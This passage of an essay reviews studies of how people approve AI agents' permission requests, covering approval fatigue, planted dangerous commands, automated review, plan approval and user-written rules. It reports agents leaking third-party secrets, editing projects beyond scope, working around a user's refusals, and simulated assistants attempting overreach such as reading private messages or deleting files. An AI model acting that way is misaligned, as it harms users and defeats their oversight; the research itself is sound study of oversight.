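Participants may also have changed their minds when the assistant asked for data. The table offers some support for this, because they shared 67% of the data they had wrongly judged unnecessary, compared with 38% of the data they had rightly judged unnecessary. Something at the permission stage apparently helped them recognise data that the task needed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the earlier exercise of selecting data gave people more context for deciding. Participants could sometimes have changed their minds wrongly, if they took the request as evidence that the assistant knew better. They would still not have known what the task needed, but telling them in advance might not have prevented the mistake.

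Or participants may not have cared whether they gave more access than the task needed. A person can know that a film recommendation doesn't require their list of hobbies and see no harm in sharing it. This counts as over-permissioning because the task didn't need the list, but the person might make the same choice after careful thought. The figures don't measure how many participants felt this way.

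These results also don't show that correcting people's beliefs would reduce sharing from 78% to 38%, because Wu and colleagues didn't assign beliefs at random. The people who recognised unneeded data may have been more cautious to begin with, or the data they recognised may have been more sensitive.

Many participants did react when the assistant asked for too much, which they would not have done if they approved everything automatically. In questions that included only necessary data, 68.0% of participants chose "never share" at least once. This rose to 78.8% in questions that also included unnecessary data, even though there were fewer such questions.

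### Passports and workspace names

Participants' choices varied widely with the kind of data. They withheld passport information 54.0% of the time and Social Security numbers about 46.3% of the time, although tasks often required them. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time. For meeting details, they made the appropriate choice in 98.4% of cases. They shared the name of a workspace, a label used in office chat software such as Slack, in 88.9% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as over-permissioning.

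Participants seem to have paid more attention to how sensitive the data seemed than to whether the task needed it. Uniform carelessness explains the results less well, because careless people would have approved the passport as readily as the meeting. Judging by sensitivity can lead a traveller to refuse the passport number that an international booking requires, and to share a workspace name without asking whether the task needs it.

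These errors have different consequences. A missing passport number stops the booking, so the traveller soon finds out and can supply it. An unnecessary workspace name may never be noticed, but it is unlikely to do much harm. People's judgement therefore looks worse when every unneeded item counts equally than it would if each were weighted by the harm it could do. Some refusals may also have been better than the scoring implies, since Wu and colleagues point out that a made-up value could sometimes replace a child's real name without affecting the task.

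In some areas, participants who said they were concerned were also more cautious. Those who named travel as an area of concern chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel data, compared with 36.0% among all participants. For finance, the figures were almost identical (22.4% and 22.2%), perhaps because even people who hadn't named finance were careful with it. Participants also distinguished between sources within one area. For travel tasks, they chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for the calendar but only 17.8% for cloud storage, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans. These results don't fit a privacy paradox in which concern has no bearing on behaviour.

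### Leaks inside a helpful reply

Wu and colleagues' participants saw the name of each type of data before deciding. Unneeded information is harder to spot in a message that an agent has already written. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) studied this in an early experiment, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*. They gave each of 300 US participants one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work or helping a friend with a job opportunity. Participants wrote their own reply, then compared it with one that an agent had written using invented emails, notes and calendar entries.

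The researchers selected only agent replies that leaked sensitive information. In the job scenario, for example, the agent told the friend about another candidate's traumatic experience. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen.

Of the participants, 48.0% preferred the agent's reply or thought both replies were good. The researchers then listed the leaked items, explained whose information had reached whom, and asked how harmful each disclosure would be. On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. The replies they chose disclosed 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both good" counts as choosing the agent's reply.

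The standard in this experiment is what people think once they know about the leak, which is closer to regret than to what the task needed. By that standard, 21.3% of participants missed something they cared about, because they accepted the agent's reply without mentioning privacy and then rated the leaks as harmful when the researchers pointed them out. More than half of this group had praised the reply for being detailed, so the leaked information may have made it look better.

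Another group, about 19.3% of participants, accepted the agent's reply and still saw no harm after reading the list of leaks, which looks like a difference in values rather than a mistake. A further 9.7% had disclosed the same harmful items in their own drafts. Zhang, Guo and Li compare this group's behavior to the privacy paradox, but these participants also rated the harm only afterwards, so they may not have thought about it while writing. Only 28.3% of participants chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason.

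The replies came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers chose replies that contained leaks, so the experiment does not show how often current agents leak. Describing each leak and the people affected may also have made it seem worse. The evidence that people missed the leaks is stronger than the estimate of how much those leaks would have bothered them.

### What people accept when an agent does the sharing

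People draw much finer distinctions when someone points out the details. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 people nine versions of each private message, which varied in how much they revealed and how clearly they identified the person concerned. In a scenario about a woman who had survived violence from her partner, the vaguest version said that a friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing one gave her name, where she went jogging and which support group she had attended. The researchers highlighted the details and identifiers, and participants marked each version as acceptable or not.

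Each participant imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. Some were to imagine that the sender had written the message, and others that the sender's AI agent had shared it automatically. Participants gave 1,681 sets of nine answers across 61 scenarios. In 72% of these sets, they accepted some versions and rejected others. A permission prompt that offers only "allow" or "refuse" for health information would not capture such a preference.

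Delegating to an agent had no statistically significant effect on overall acceptance, but it made people more cautious about identifying details. When senders shared information about themselves, being identifiable lowered acceptance if an agent sent the message but made little difference if they wrote it themselves.

However, the highlighting helped participants spot the sensitive passages. In the 2024 experiment, where nobody pointed these out, many participants overlooked disclosures that they later called harmful. Both results are consistent with people caring about what an agent reveals but often failing to notice it. Failing to notice can't be the only reason people share too much, because Wu and colleagues named the data and warned participants on every permission question, and participants still shared things they had judged unnecessary.

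Participants also agreed less with one another when an agent did the sharing. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.31 among senders and from 0.51 to 0.35 among recipients. A rule about what an agent may reveal will therefore suit fewer people than the same rule for a human assistant. Guo and colleagues did not establish why agreement fell, but participants may have pictured agents of very different competence.

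### What software practitioners understand about their agents

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved and only 0.9% said they didn't understand at all, but 62.6% also doubted whether agents were really taking the actions they claimed to take.

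The interviews help reconcile these answers. Practitioners were fairly confident about what they could see, such as changed files, command logs and the finished code. They were less sure how an agent decided what to do, when it would ask for permission, or what happened to their data. One interviewee said it was impossible to tell what an agent's sub-agents (helper agents that it gives parts of a task) were doing. Technical knowledge didn't always help, since another interviewee understood the basics of machine learning but not what the coding tool did in the background.

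So practitioners may judge a visible change well and still misjudge the access involved in making it. Reviewing the code afterwards can show that an agent edited the right file, but not which other files it read.

Most practitioners described sensible rules for granting access. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only requests, 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits, and 67.3% were less willing when a request didn't fit the task. Among the practitioners, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never grant access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights over the whole machine.

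These rules can conflict. Read-only access to a folder seems safe, but it lets the agent read any password saved in a file there. A user who would never knowingly share a password may share one by approving access to the folder.

Granting only what a task needs can also be tedious, and practitioners did not always do it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace when asking it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. The interviewee could have known beforehand that the task needed only one project's files. Another interviewee approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something different. Better judgement about access would have prevented the first problem, but perhaps not the second.

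All of these findings are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues did not watch the practitioners work. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. They also note that people usually overestimate their own understanding, so the 73.0% is better evidence of practitioners' confidence than of their knowledge.

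Misunderstanding can also make an agent seem more intrusive than it is. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who used agents that operate a computer through its screen. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or passed on. Some wrongly believed the agents could collect internal company files stored on their laptops. Fourteen of the 15 were men and all had degrees, so they are a poor guide to users in general, but they show that ignorance doesn't always make people too trusting. Someone who overestimates what an agent can reach may refuse useful access, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why Wu and colleagues' participants leaned towards sharing.

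### Who decides what a task needs

Wu and colleagues measured over-permissioning against their own list of what each task required. They specified 21 tools, including the functions each offered and the data each needed. A language model then wrote requests that called for those tools, and three of the researchers reviewed the requests. If the list left out data that would have improved the result, the study overstates how often people shared too much.

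This objection applies less to the 38% figure than to the others, because it covers cases where the participant had reached the same verdict as the researchers.

How far people agree about need is itself uncertain. For Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, 599 people assessed messages written by AI agents. Pairs of assessors agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information, and 75.8% of the time on whether it left out something relevant to the task. These figures look similar, but assessors marked only 16.5% of messages as leaving something out. Two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree with probability

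0.835² + 0.165² ≈ 0.72,

so their agreement about omissions was only slightly better than chance. For leaks, chance agreement would have been about 51%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assessors, who saw the messages but not the emails and files behind them, and who had few omissions on which to agree. Even so, it suggests that people find it easier to agree that a message reveals too much than to agree on what it ought to contain.

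The imagined scenarios are a more serious limitation. None of Wu and colleagues' participants put their own passport number at risk, so they lost nothing by saying yes. The invitation to train an assistant may also have encouraged them to cooperate, but the warnings and privacy questions pushed them towards refusing, and they had no real task to finish. A traveller with a half-completed booking has more to lose by sharing too much, but also more reason to approve the request. The tendency to share may well carry over to real use, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

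Researchers could avoid some of these problems by letting people use an agent with their own accounts and recording which permissions they grant. They could then rerun each task with less access to see which permissions the agent didn't need.

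## Whether an approval shows judgement or habit

Software companies already record what people permit while working with their own accounts and files. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. The software acts on an approval whether or not the user understood the request. Beauchamp and Faden's standard is stricter, counting an approval as consent only if the person substantially understood what they were allowing. The approval rate therefore can't be used to tell how many approvals were considered and how many were habit.

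### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts without reviewing them. Its earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. But the right approval rate depends on how many prompts should be refused. Suppose 10 in 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%, higher than that of Anthropic's users.

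| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Stops every danger but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses only harmless prompts | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A reviewer who stops every danger and one who stops none can both approve 97% of prompts. They differ in how often they refuse dangerous prompts compared with harmless ones. If a reviewer refuses both at the same rate, their answers don't depend on the danger. Ordinary usage records are rarely enough for this comparison, because someone would first have to work out which prompts were dangerous. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a dangerous prompt.

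### One dangerous command in each session

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed.

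Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated review, which blocked 937 (89%).

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the automated review to approve would have stopped only six more commands than automated review alone. About one command in ten got past both.

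The behavioural economists' view predicts that people will approve prompts without judging them. If people refused risky requests much more often than harmless ones, that would count against this view. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. The comparison is rough because these are different groups of people, but it suggests that danger makes a refusal more likely, and that some people were reading the prompts.

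Even so, an approval from such a reviewer carries very little information. Suppose that one prompt in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve 97% of harmless prompts and 86.4% of dangerous ones. Among the prompts they approve, the share that is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089.

The approval lowers the chance that the action is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%. Approval by automated review would lower it to about 0.11%. This assumes that the review allows 11% of dangerous actions, as in this study, and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 of its employees' real actions.

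Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then they refused clearly dangerous commands hardly more often than ordinary users refuse typical ones. The automated review's block rate stayed flat.

Tiredness may not account for the whole decline. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more of them, so the testers who passed 50 prompts may have included a larger share who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers reached that point, or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

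### Fatigue, or a sensible saving of effort

When people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, it is usually called approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that boredom is only part of the problem. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each step as an expert would, keeping track of the agent's plan and foreseeing what could go wrong. Under that load, people tend to fall back on quick, automatic judgements, and routine decisions make this more likely.

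In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, planned to read nothing and only test whether the result worked.

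This behaviour may still be reasonable. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, so reading 1,000 takes nearly three hours. If ten of them are dangerous and a careful reader would catch them all, preventing each accident takes about 17 minutes of reading, which is worthwhile if the accident is a deleted database. But if only one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, preventing one accident takes about 278 hours, and for most work it makes sense to approve prompts without reading them properly. Anthropic does not report how common dangerous prompts are in ordinary use, so we can't tell from its approval rate whether users are being careless or making sensible use of their time.

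The fall in refusals during a session also has a partly reasonable explanation. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has grounds to expect that the next one will be harmless. This justifies reading less, but not approving a danger that one has read and understood. A tester who approved the planted command for this reason relied on a sensible guess about prompts in general, without judging that command.

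People could save effort more safely by reading only the risky requests, but they have to look at a request to find out whether it is risky. In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have triggered this extra care in anyone who glanced at them and knew what they meant.

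A user can read an approval prompt closely, approve it, and still not have understood enough to consent to the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and counts the user's review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt may show an instruction to run a script but not the script's contents.

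### Earlier research on security warnings

Researchers faced the same question about older software. In 2010, the field experiment *Trained to accept?* showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. Users were less likely to agree when the wording was polite or when the button labels stressed that the choice was voluntary. The paper's explanation is that licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one, so a familiar appearance could matter more than what the dialog asked.

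Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland*, published in 2013, used data from more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. So users stopped at most of these warnings, although other studies had given warnings a poor reputation.

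Browsers rarely show malware warnings, and do so because they have already found a reason for concern. An agent's permission prompt often appears only because the action belongs to a class that requires asking. The history therefore fits the idea that people learn how much attention a type of message deserves, and they learn from most permission prompts that these deserve very little. It doesn't show that people ignore every warning.

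In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs. They mostly accepted its choices without further thought, but when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they almost always examined it first. Similarly, a traveller may ignore an agent's browsing but check the fare before paying.

People can examine an action and still misjudge it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study with 36 participants, people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence varied little between tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied considerably. A system that measured oversight by how much people clicked, tested or read would have rated them diligent.

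### Players who were looking for danger

People do much better when they expect a threat. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players gain points for correct decisions and lose them for approving threats or blocking safe commands.

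The average player missed about a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The gap may be wider for comparable commands, because players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, and Anthropic describes the commands in its study as clearly dangerous.

The players had several advantages over the testers. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so anyone who approved everything would soon have lost points. Players also knew that spotting threats was the whole task, while the testers were trying to finish some coding and met one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts. Wauters's players were volunteers, and many probably came from a programmers' forum where the game had attracted attention. Because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate a cause. But ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the testers' approvals, since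 many people can evidently recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one.

Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused certain harmless commands about half the time. Such refusals would quickly become intolerable in ordinary work. If 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses a fifth of the harmless ones interrupts the agent 198 times unnecessarily and stops at most 10 dangerous commands.

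At the other extreme, 7% of players approved every command, although the game had told them to expect threats. About 65% of players approved one harmless-looking command even though the agent's log, displayed just above the request, showed what it would really do. Time pressure may have led them to skip the log. It could also explain why players missed more threats towards the end of a run, which would otherwise look like fatigue.

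### Whether people judge a plan better than a step

Claude Code can also propose a plan for a whole task and ask the user to approve it before making any changes. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that users scrutinise plans more. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives once per task, and concerns what the user wants done, so people plausibly judge it better.

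However, the two rejection rates measure different things. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who doesn't accept a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change. A developer who only wants to move one step of a ten-step plan therefore counts among the 39%. People who ask for a plan may also expect to revise it, whereas a prompt to run a single command leaves little to revise.

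The base-rate problem also applies to plans. A 39% rejection rate means that users approve many poor plans if 60% of plans need changes, but reject many good ones if only 10% do. The rate does show that people don't approve plans automatically, but to measure how well they judge plans, researchers have to test them with plans whose flaws are known.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran such a test with 248 people. An agent planned six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. In one, a single step combined two actions, which led the agent to leave out a transaction. Some participants could edit the plan, some could intervene as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither.

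Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted sound plans about 87% of the time and distrusted flawed ones only about 13% of the time. The averages would be the same if about 87% of people trusted any plan they were shown. Being able to edit the plans did not help participants match their trust to a plan's quality. It slightly improved the plan that had combined two actions, but made all three sound plans worse on average. Most participants who could edit did so at least once, so they were engaged with the plans but weren't good at telling which ones needed changes.

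In one task, asking participants smaller questions worked better. The agent had a sound plan for a trip but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the description. It got the task right in 3% to 6% of cases when it ran without intervention, and in 22% or 23% when participants could step in during execution. Participants couldn't have caught the mistake by checking the plan, because the agent hadn't made it yet. This is consistent with the idea that much of what people delegate becomes clear only as the agent works, although more than three quarters of participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

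Approving a plan can also make people less watchful afterwards. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 experienced developers described in interviews how they supervise coding agents. They worked hard on drafting plans but rarely watched the agents work. Several later treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. Claude Code allows something similar, since one way of accepting a plan also turns on automated review for the steps that follow. The user is then relying on their closer review of the plan to cover actions it may not mention.

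The developers were interviewed in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same large company as the researchers. The study by He and colleagues tested an older generation of agents on people whose only stake in the bookings was a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Neither study rules out that people judge plans better when the work is their own. But the claim that larger questions produce better judgement is currently based on a rejection rate that counts requests for changes as well as refusals.

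### Testers with nothing to lose and a company with a product

The same doubt about stakes applies to Anthropic's testers. They were not protecting their own code, and the vendor was paying them to work through a coding session. Research on older warnings suggests that stakes matter. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which people dismissed a series of security dialogs until one contained an instruction to respond differently. In a second version, participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and lost everything they had earned if they ignored the instruction. Across 1,236 participants, having money at stake significantly reduced careless answers, and a larger bonus had more effect than a small one, but people still got used to the dialogs.

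Some testers may also have read the dangerous command, judged correctly that it could do no damage in an artificial project, and approved it to get on with the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% would then understate how often people notice danger in their own work. But this can't fully explain the results unless testers also became more sure of their safety as the session went on, since refusals fell to 5%. Wauters's players also had nothing real to lose, yet they caught most of the threats when that was their goal.

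Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The people in these sessions were guarding their own work, but they had chosen their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier things. Another model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but isn't strong evidence by itself.

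Anthropic had an interest in the result. Its announcement that automated review would become the default included the study and presented fewer interruptions as a way to get more work out of the product. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands on which it compared its own software with ordinary human reviewers. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but Anthropic did not report how often either the software or the people refused harmless prompts during the study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval fatigue as a weakness of asking about each action, but it bases this on statements by Anthropic and another AI company, Perplexity, so it is not independent confirmation.

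Anthropic's motive is a better reason to doubt the 89% for automated review than the 13.6% for humans. In the company's earlier test, automated review missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its task, and Anthropic conceded that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off relying on it. The choice of commands is less likely to explain the low refusal rate for humans, because Anthropic would have had to pick commands that look harmless to people, and it describes the ones it used as clearly dangerous. An outside team could settle much of this by planting similar prompts in people's real projects and recording refusals of both harmless and dangerous requests.

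### Reading consent into a click

A developer may reasonably decide that the approval prompts for a throwaway prototype aren't worth reading. This decision resembles a patient's general waiver more than consent to each treatment, because the developer accepts the risk of whatever the agent asks to do without authorising any particular action in Beauchamp and Faden's stricter sense. If the developer then approves 200 requests unread, the log will look the same as if each one had been considered.

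The difference between judgement and habit matters when software learns from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that a user may approve something repeatedly out of habit or fatigue, or because of a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as lasting permission to make the same decision for them.

Automated reviewers also have to judge whether a user has consented. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewing model had allowed, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and in others had made a general request to tidy something up that didn't mention the destructive step. The model hadn't checked whether this apparent consent covered the action in question.

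Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had set. A log of refusals doesn't show whether the user objected to one action or to the whole approach.

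## Whether framing and defaults change what people delegate

Another way to test how settled people's views are is to present the same request differently. Someone who has decided that an agent shouldn't read their private messages should refuse however the product asks. If people delegate reasonably, presentation should matter only when it gives them information about the risk. In the gift-card and MIT experiments, presentation alone changed people's choices about privacy, and behavioural economists expect framing and defaults to change what people delegate too.

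### Seven unrequested actions under three permission designs

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered experiment in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant for one day of tasks that included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and tidying up travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, and no real money or data was at stake.

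The groups differed in how they gave permission. In the first group, 34 participants allowed or denied each action. In the second, 44 participants had automated review, in which a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, 35 participants began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan preselected none of these options. Five harmless actions fell outside the four kinds and ran automatically.

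The table gives the share of participants who approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Asked about every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
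| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who had written their own rules approved each of the seven actions more often than either of the other groups did. All three groups approved the airport call most often and the public post least often, so the design seems to have raised approval for every action without making people indifferent to what they were approving.

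In the group that decided on every action, the insurance, the deletion, the bank transactions and the private messages each got 12 approvals from the 34 participants. These actions are quite different, so about a dozen people may have been approving nearly everything, although the totals can't show whether they were the same people each time.

The rules did little to limit the assistant because most of them only required it to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

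Choosing "ask" can be sensible when someone doesn't know what an assistant will try to delete, and a blanket refusal would have blocked useful actions in three of the four categories. In the fourth, private information, every attempt was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules. Yet many also chose "ask" after expressing a firm view. Before the task, participants judged two examples of each kind of action. In 22 cases, a rule writer gave the same firm answer to both, either "do it automatically" or "never", but in only 11 of these did they write the matching rule.

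### Whether the extra approvals are real

The approval rates are hard to compare because the other two groups had to decide on all seven overreach actions, while rule writers saw only those they had set to "ask". People who would have refused to let the assistant read their messages may have written a "never" rule, which would have excluded them from that row of the table.

This selection can't explain the whole difference. The 35 rule writers had 245 opportunities for overreach and approved 133 of them. Even if they had refused every action that their rules had already settled, their approval rate would have been 54%, still higher than 40.3% or 46.1%. Including the actions that their rules allowed, 60% went ahead.

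The main preregistered comparison includes all seven actions for every participant. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions.

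Recruitment is a more serious problem. Yan initially assigned people at random, but later sent all new recruits to the rules group because it was too small. Without these later recruits, the gap between rule writers and people who decided on every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but there were only 16 rule writers, compared with 34 and 44 people in the other groups. If each participant in this initial sample was equally likely to join any group, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 600 times.

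One possible reason is that more people gave up when they had to write rules first. Those who stayed might then have been unusually cooperative, and so perhaps more likely to approve what the assistant proposed. That would create a difference between the groups even if writing rules had no effect on anyone. Random assignment doesn't prevent this if people leave the groups at different rates.

If the effect is real, its cause is unclear, and Yan acknowledges that the experiment can't establish it. People who have written rules may feel that they have already taken care of safety and relax when a prompt appears. This would resemble the earlier finding that people disclosed more when they had more control over publication. Rule writers also saw fewer routine requests, which may have made overreach stand out less. But the group with automated review saw only three required actions among its ten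 prompts and approved overreach much less often than rule writers.

Yan told participants in the automated review group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fit the request, so each prompt was a mild warning. They still approved slightly more overreach than people who received no such warning. The reviewing model flagged every overreach action, but that stopped an action only if the participant refused it.

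Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might be glad of an unrequested call to confirm a flight. Participants' earlier answers are a better guide to what they wanted. On 56 occasions, the assistant asked a rule writer about an overreach action after that person had said "never" to a matching example. The rule writers approved the action 24 times (43%).

Even this difference may partly reflect wording. The earlier questions included a reminder that the user hadn't requested the action, such as "your private messages, which you didn't ask it to touch". The prompt during the task was only "Read your private messages". People who answered the prompt differently may have forgotten that they hadn't requested the action, or they may have changed their minds on seeing an actual case. Testing this would require showing the same prompt with and without the reminder.

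Rule writers felt about as much in control as everyone else, despite blocking less. They answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but saved little time. Including the time spent writing rules, they took 129 seconds, compared with 142 for people who decided on every action, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

In other consent requests, how much control people feel they have is also a poor guide to how much they actually have. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), making one option harder to choose slightly increased people's sense of control.

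Yan was the study's only author, so no co-author checked which actions should count as overreach. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to an institutional review board, but participants gave informed consent. Yan preregistered the study and released the data, which reduces the risk of selective reporting, but the comparison of approval rates was exploratory. Yan had predicted that rules would save time and would match people's earlier preferences better than automated review did, and neither prediction held.

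The experiment also changed the whole permission design rather than just the framing. Rule writers had a different task, made some decisions at a different time and saw different prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that approval of an identical action can depend on the system around it, but weak evidence about which part of the system matters. An independent team should repeat it with equal groups and record who drops out.

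### Asking for a result without asking for the cheating

Framing can affect how much discretion people give an agent. A traveller claiming expenses could tell an agent to add a dinner that never happened, or just to get as much money back as possible. The second instruction might lead the agent to make the same false claim without the traveller asking for it.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments on whether the form of an instruction makes people more willing to request cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Reporting the true rolls paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

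In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

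| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The last figure exaggerates the effect of the dial. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose "maximize accuracy", so someone who set the dial at random would have had a one in seven chance (14%) of counting as honest. Turning it one notch towards profit counted as partial cheating, although it changed the result very little. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

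A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of which method was available, and they cheated at similar rates to people in the first experiment. This matters because real users also choose whether to delegate.

In a separate check, people's most common expectations about how each set of training examples would affect the program were accurate, so ignorance of what it would do is an unlikely explanation. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating morally easier because people don't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. If so, some users may leave an agent's methods open on purpose. They would not be misjudging what they delegate, though their vague requests would be misleading about what they were willing to accept.

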